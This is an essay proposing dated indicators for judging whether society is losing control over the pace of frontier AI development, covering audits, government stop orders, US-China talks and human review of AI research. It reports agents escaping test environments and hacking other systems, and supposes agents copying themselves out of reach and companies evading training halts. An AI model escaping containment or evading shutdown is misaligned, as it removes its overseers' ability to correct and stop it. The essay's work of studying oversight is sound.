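Eight indicators seem worth watching. Each needs a deadline, since anyone who says it is too early to judge should be able to say when it won't be. The deadlines below all fall by the end of 2027, because Amodei's "country of geniuses" could arrive by mid-2028 and a test that takes until 2030 may be useless. The exact thresholds are judgement calls, but setting them in advance makes the results harder to explain away.

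### Is AI improving more slowly?

The obvious check is whether capabilities grow more slowly after companies promise to slow them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that growth continues, their successors in late 2027 would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

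The research group Epoch AI runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, 5 points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on 9 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra launched. Epoch AI had put the usual rise at about 14 points a year, or a little over 2 points in two months.

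In the two months after Amodei called for slower progress, the record rose about twice as fast as usual, and his own company set the new record. Much of the work on a model released in November probably happened before September, though, and two releases are too few to show a trend. The autumn's commitments should affect models released in 2027.

A doubling time of six months or more for those models would be a clear slowdown, because their time horizons would then grow at most fourfold in a year. On Epoch's index, the record would rise from 174 to about 189 by the end of 2027 at the usual rate, to about 182 at half that rate, and to about 204 at double that rate.

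The measurements are rough. METR (2026) warned in March that the confidence intervals on its time horizons often span a factor of two in each direction, partly because only about 230 tasks covered everything from one second to more than 20 hours. With errors that large, nobody could reliably tell a 270-hour horizon from the 110 hours or so that a six-month doubling time would produce. The doubling time is safer to watch. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that it moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, even though one kind of error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. (A doubling time based on one year of releases would still be noisier than one based on the whole series.)

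High scores can also overstate what models can do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

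An apparent slowdown could also be mistaken for regained control. A company could release models more slowly while improving its internal ones as fast as ever. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress hasn't sped up apart from a single jump, but that the internal models rule this out. Capabilities could also grow more slowly because companies run short of chips or electricity, in which case nobody would have regained control. Epoch AI, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), estimates how fast the computing capacity for running AI agents has grown and expects the pace to fall.

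Both readings predict fast growth until somebody agrees to a limit, but they predict different outcomes afterwards. If control is intact, growth should fall when companies or governments decide to reduce it.

### Do companies keep their promises to each other?

In January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Such offers require no sacrifice until competitors accept them. If rivals did agree to pause, a company in an assurance game would pause as promised, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would find a reason not to.

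Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research could provide a test. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait in, say, March 2027, Anthropic would have less to lose from a longer one. If Anthropic then extended its wait to 30 days and OpenAI followed, the two companies would be coordinating, though modestly. If Anthropic instead dropped the wait or invented exceptions, its talk of slowing down together would have been a poor guide to what it would do.

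By December, no leading company had publicly matched the wait, so nobody had run this test. The end of June 2027 is a reasonable deadline for matching it, because a company can adopt a 14-day rule with a single memo. After a match, six months is long enough to see whether both sides keep to the rule. If nobody matches it, that is mild evidence for the lost-control reading, though rivals may just think it's a bad rule.

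A kept promise would be only limited evidence, because the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do as long as the wait is voluntary. A promise to hold back a finished model for three months while a rival sells a better one would be much harder to keep, so keeping it would be stronger evidence.

### Do rivals punish a company that holds back?

OpenAI already gave up a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, but its rivals kept releasing models. Google DeepMind had released four in seven weeks by 18 November, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the tester's index in October, while only selected users had access. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2.

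But OpenAI's setback was short. Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and roughly tied Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. Shelving a model seems to have lost OpenAI some weeks near the top, but the company remained competitive. People who say that no developer can risk holding back would predict a bigger setback.

Anthropic's delay to its next model will be another test case. If the lost-control reading is right, rivals will use the delay to pull ahead, and Anthropic will shorten its next delay or stop delaying. If the too-early reading is right, the gap will close as OpenAI's did, or a rival will decide to delay something too. By the end of September 2027, people should be able to see whether Anthropic has fallen well behind and whether it blames the delay.

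It is hard to know what the rivals would have done anyway. Google presumably planned most of its autumn releases before OpenAI shelved anything. A company may also fall behind because its new model is disappointing, and then claim that it was being careful.

### Can outsiders check what companies are doing?

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The list is wide, though it doesn't include xAI. But a pilot isn't the same as having embedded evaluators, and only Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

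The most thorough trial of outside checking so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which produced the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

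This let the public compare what Anthropic had said publicly with what it had said privately. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded that factor. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. By that measure the public statement was technically true, but it wasn't very helpful because it left out how close the figure was to 2.

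But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting details that could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible reason if you want AI to slow down. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. One of its team members also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, which is the kind of temptation Karpf worries about.

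The more serious problem for a slowdown is that Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research would need auditors to make that check. One dropped check at one company doesn't prove the check is impossible, but it is a discouraging start for a method that would have to work at every leading company and eventually in China.

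If control is intact, evaluators should be working inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI by the end of 2027, and should have completed at least one such check of computing power and published the result. If control is declining, their access will probably stay patchy and shrink when the findings become embarrassing. The number of evaluators could be misleading, since a company can let them in and still keep them away from what matters.

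### Can a government stop a model?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

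Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. A company might decide to pay that and carry on, so the Commission's power over market access is probably the stronger threat. The Commission hadn't publicly restricted a frontier model by early December. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

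It isn't clear whether the law applies to what went wrong. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could block a finished model's release in Europe but couldn't regulate it while its developer was testing it in California.

The United States has gone further in practice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order under export control rules to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders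 Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had been out for three days when the order came.

Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It argued that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models, such as GPT-5.5, had it too, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic complied anyway, and shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of obeying. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

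### What an order obeyed or defied would show

The June order shows that a government could take two of the world's most advanced models offline at once, against their developer's wishes. This counts against the claim that nobody can stop AI. But the order was easy to obey. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on a three-day-old model, Anthropic could keep selling its other models, training could continue, and the halt lasted less than three weeks.

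Suppose a government gives one of two orders in 2027. The easy order takes one new model offline for a few weeks, as in June. The hard order makes every frontier company under its authority stop training for six months. As in the earlier example, the starting probability that society is losing control of the pace is 30 percent. The chances below are illustrative.

| Order | What companies do | Chance if society is losing control | Chance if it retains control | Belief afterwards |
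|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Obey | 0.90 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Easy | Defy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 81% |
| Hard | Obey | 0.40 | 0.90 | 16% |
| Hard | Defy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 72% |

The last column uses the same calculation as before. For example, if companies obey the hard order, the value is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63), or 0.16.

Obedience in June should reassure people only slightly, because the order was easy to follow. Refusal would have been a sign that something was badly wrong. We would learn much more from whether an order to stop all training was obeyed. Giving that order would also show that at least one government was willing to stop training, which nobody can currently say of Washington.

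A company that defied an order to stop training would probably do so quietly. It could stop its official training run but have its existing models keep searching for better methods, move the work to another country, or split one large run into several that each fall below the legal limit. Inspectors would need to check for these things before anyone announced that the order had worked. A company that stops training and challenges the order in court isn't defying it, even if the company wins, because courts are one of the ways societies control governments.

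The company might also try to obey an order to switch off its AI agents but be unable to, because they had copied themselves to servers it couldn't find. That would be a loss of control of the AI systems, and even the most careful legislation wouldn't help.

If the too-early reading is right, by the end of 2027 some authority should have a clear legal power to stop a training run or the internal use of a model, and should have used it if a company's tests went badly enough. If the lost-control reading is right, governments should fail to create or use such powers after serious incidents, or companies should find ways around them. An unused power is the hardest case to interpret, because it may mean that every company behaved well.

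### Does the hotline lead to limits?

Contact between the United States and China has got as far as a hotline for incidents. If the two governments are willing and able to go further, formal talks on a specific limit, or on inspecting each other's data centres, should begin by the end of 2027, though a treaty by then would be remarkable. The deadline for talks is fair by historical standards, because five countries were negotiating about nuclear tests 13 months after Nehru's proposal.

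The lost-control reading predicts more calls and summits but no numerical limits. So does a version of the too-early reading in which Washington could negotiate limits but would rather win, so a lack of limits by the end of 2027 would fit both. Progress would be more informative, because if both governments let inspectors count chips, it would be hard to maintain that rivals can't coordinate on AI.

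Talks can also be misleading evidence, because either side might negotiate to slow the other down or to look responsible. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while coordinating with China, and in November he asked Congress for three bills in that area, according to Mowshowitz. The controls might make China more or less willing to negotiate, and if talks failed, it would be hard to know whether coordination was impossible or the terms were bad.

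### Who checks the work when AI does the research?

To judge how much control people have given up, we need to know the share of AI research that AI does without any person reviewing it. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code by June, but an engineer may read every line of that code before using it.

That share still seems to be low for the most important work. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But AI is speeding up the people who do this work. METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI. It estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index are rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5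 to 2.8.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for the researchers. (Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.) The calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
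2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only the work increases, discoveries rise with the square root of the work. Three times as many discoveries therefore need nine times as much work, and twice as many need four times.
3. The easy discoveries come first, so researchers need still more work to keep up the pace. Cotra's estimate is about tenfold today, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

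A researcher who spends an hour a day checking results would need ten hours to check them as carefully if the work increased tenfold. The researcher could slow down, check only a tenth of the work, or hand the checking to another AI. A company in a close race will be tempted not to slow down.

If control is intact, companies should keep people in charge of important decisions even when that slows them down. If control is declining, they will cut back human review because it's the slowest step. We could count control as lost if, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator finds that a leading company lets AI choose and run most experiments for its next model without a person's approval. That date has some support. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation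 plausible by the end of the year.

A formal rule that people must approve everything could hide a decline in review, since a person who approves 500 experiments in a morning isn't reviewing them. How often reviewers reject or change something would be a better measure. But less review doesn't always mean less control. Auditors can catch fraud by checking a sample of a bank's transactions, and people could oversee AI research the same way if the AI can't tell which experiments they will check.

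### What would stopping cost?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

People are also using AI more, both at work and when dealing with the government. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Basu reported that on the day of the White House accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, which uses AI to guide people to federal services.

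These alarming figures barely help to separate the readings, because spending rises both when companies can't stop and when they choose to continue because they expect to make money. A slowdown would also cost less than the $3 trillion, since companies could use the same data centres to serve customers while they trained new models more slowly.

A practical test would be more useful. For example, a tax office could switch off its AI for a week, after making sure that staff could do urgent work by hand. If payments still went out on time, the government could still act against the company that supplies the AI. If everything stopped, the government would know that shutting down the model would also shut down much of its own tax office. By the end of 2027, a government that takes control seriously should have run such a test in at least one major service and published the result. A successful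 test could still be falsely reassuring, since staff who know the old system may retire the next year.

### Published warning signs and forecasts

Companies also have their own warning signs. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

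This indicator overlaps with those on capability growth and AI research. It gives useful warning, but it doesn't cover whether promises hold or whether a government can stop a model. Anthropic's actions after it accepts that it has crossed its threshold will matter more than the exact date.

The forecasts also mostly concern capabilities, and several have underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. If forecasters are still making the same mistake, a deadline at the end of 2027 could be too late. Epoch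 expects growth in computing capacity to slow, but not because anyone has chosen to slow it.

### The best and worst indicators

The best indicators for telling the two readings apart are whether companies obey a binding order to stop and whether they keep a promise to slow down after rivals match it. In both cases someone has already decided on a slowdown, so the outcome depends on whether they can carry it out. But it's possible that neither case will arise. The next best indicator is human review of AI research, because it shows directly whether people are giving up decisions, and companies can't postpone it until there is a treaty.

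The growth of AI capabilities before any agreement, the spending already committed and the lack of agreed limits between the US and China fit both readings. They help in judging how much time is left, but they don't prove that control is being lost, because they are mostly signs of a race that governments haven't tried to stop.

| Indicator | If control is being lost | If it is too early to say | December 2026 | Threshold and date | How it could mislead |
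|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Stays fast whatever anyone agrees | Falls after an agreement | Time horizons double every 3.6 months; Epoch record of 174 | Doubling time of 6 months or more for 2027's models | Hidden internal models; chip shortages |
| Promises between rivals | Companies back out once matched | Companies keep to matched limits | Untested | A rival matches the 14-day wait by June 2027, and both keep to it for six months | The promise may cost almost nothing |
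| Treatment of a company that holds back | Rivals pull ahead and it gives up | It catches up, or rivals delay too | OpenAI lost some weeks, then caught up | Anthropic's position by September 2027 | Rivals may have planned their releases already |
| Outside checking | Patchy, and withdrawn when awkward | Works at every leading company | Under way at Anthropic, with heavy redactions and one dropped check | Five companies and a published check of computing power by the end of 2027 | Evaluators may lack real access |
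| Legal power to stop a model | Missing, unused after incidents, or evaded | Clear, and used when needed | US order obeyed in June; EU powers in force since August | Power over training or internal use by the end of 2027 | An unused power may mean good behaviour |
| US-China contact | Talks without numbers | Talks on limits or inspection | Hotline | Formal talks by the end of 2027 | Either side may be stalling or unwilling |
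| AI research without human review | Review shrinks to save time | People keep the important decisions | Apparently low for the most important work | AI runs most experiments unapproved at a leading company by the end of 2027 | Rubber-stamping; good sampling |
| Cost of stopping | Rises until governments can't act | Rises, but services can cope without AI | Over $3 trillion committed | One major public service passes a week without AI by the end of 2027 | Data centres have other uses; staff forget old systems |
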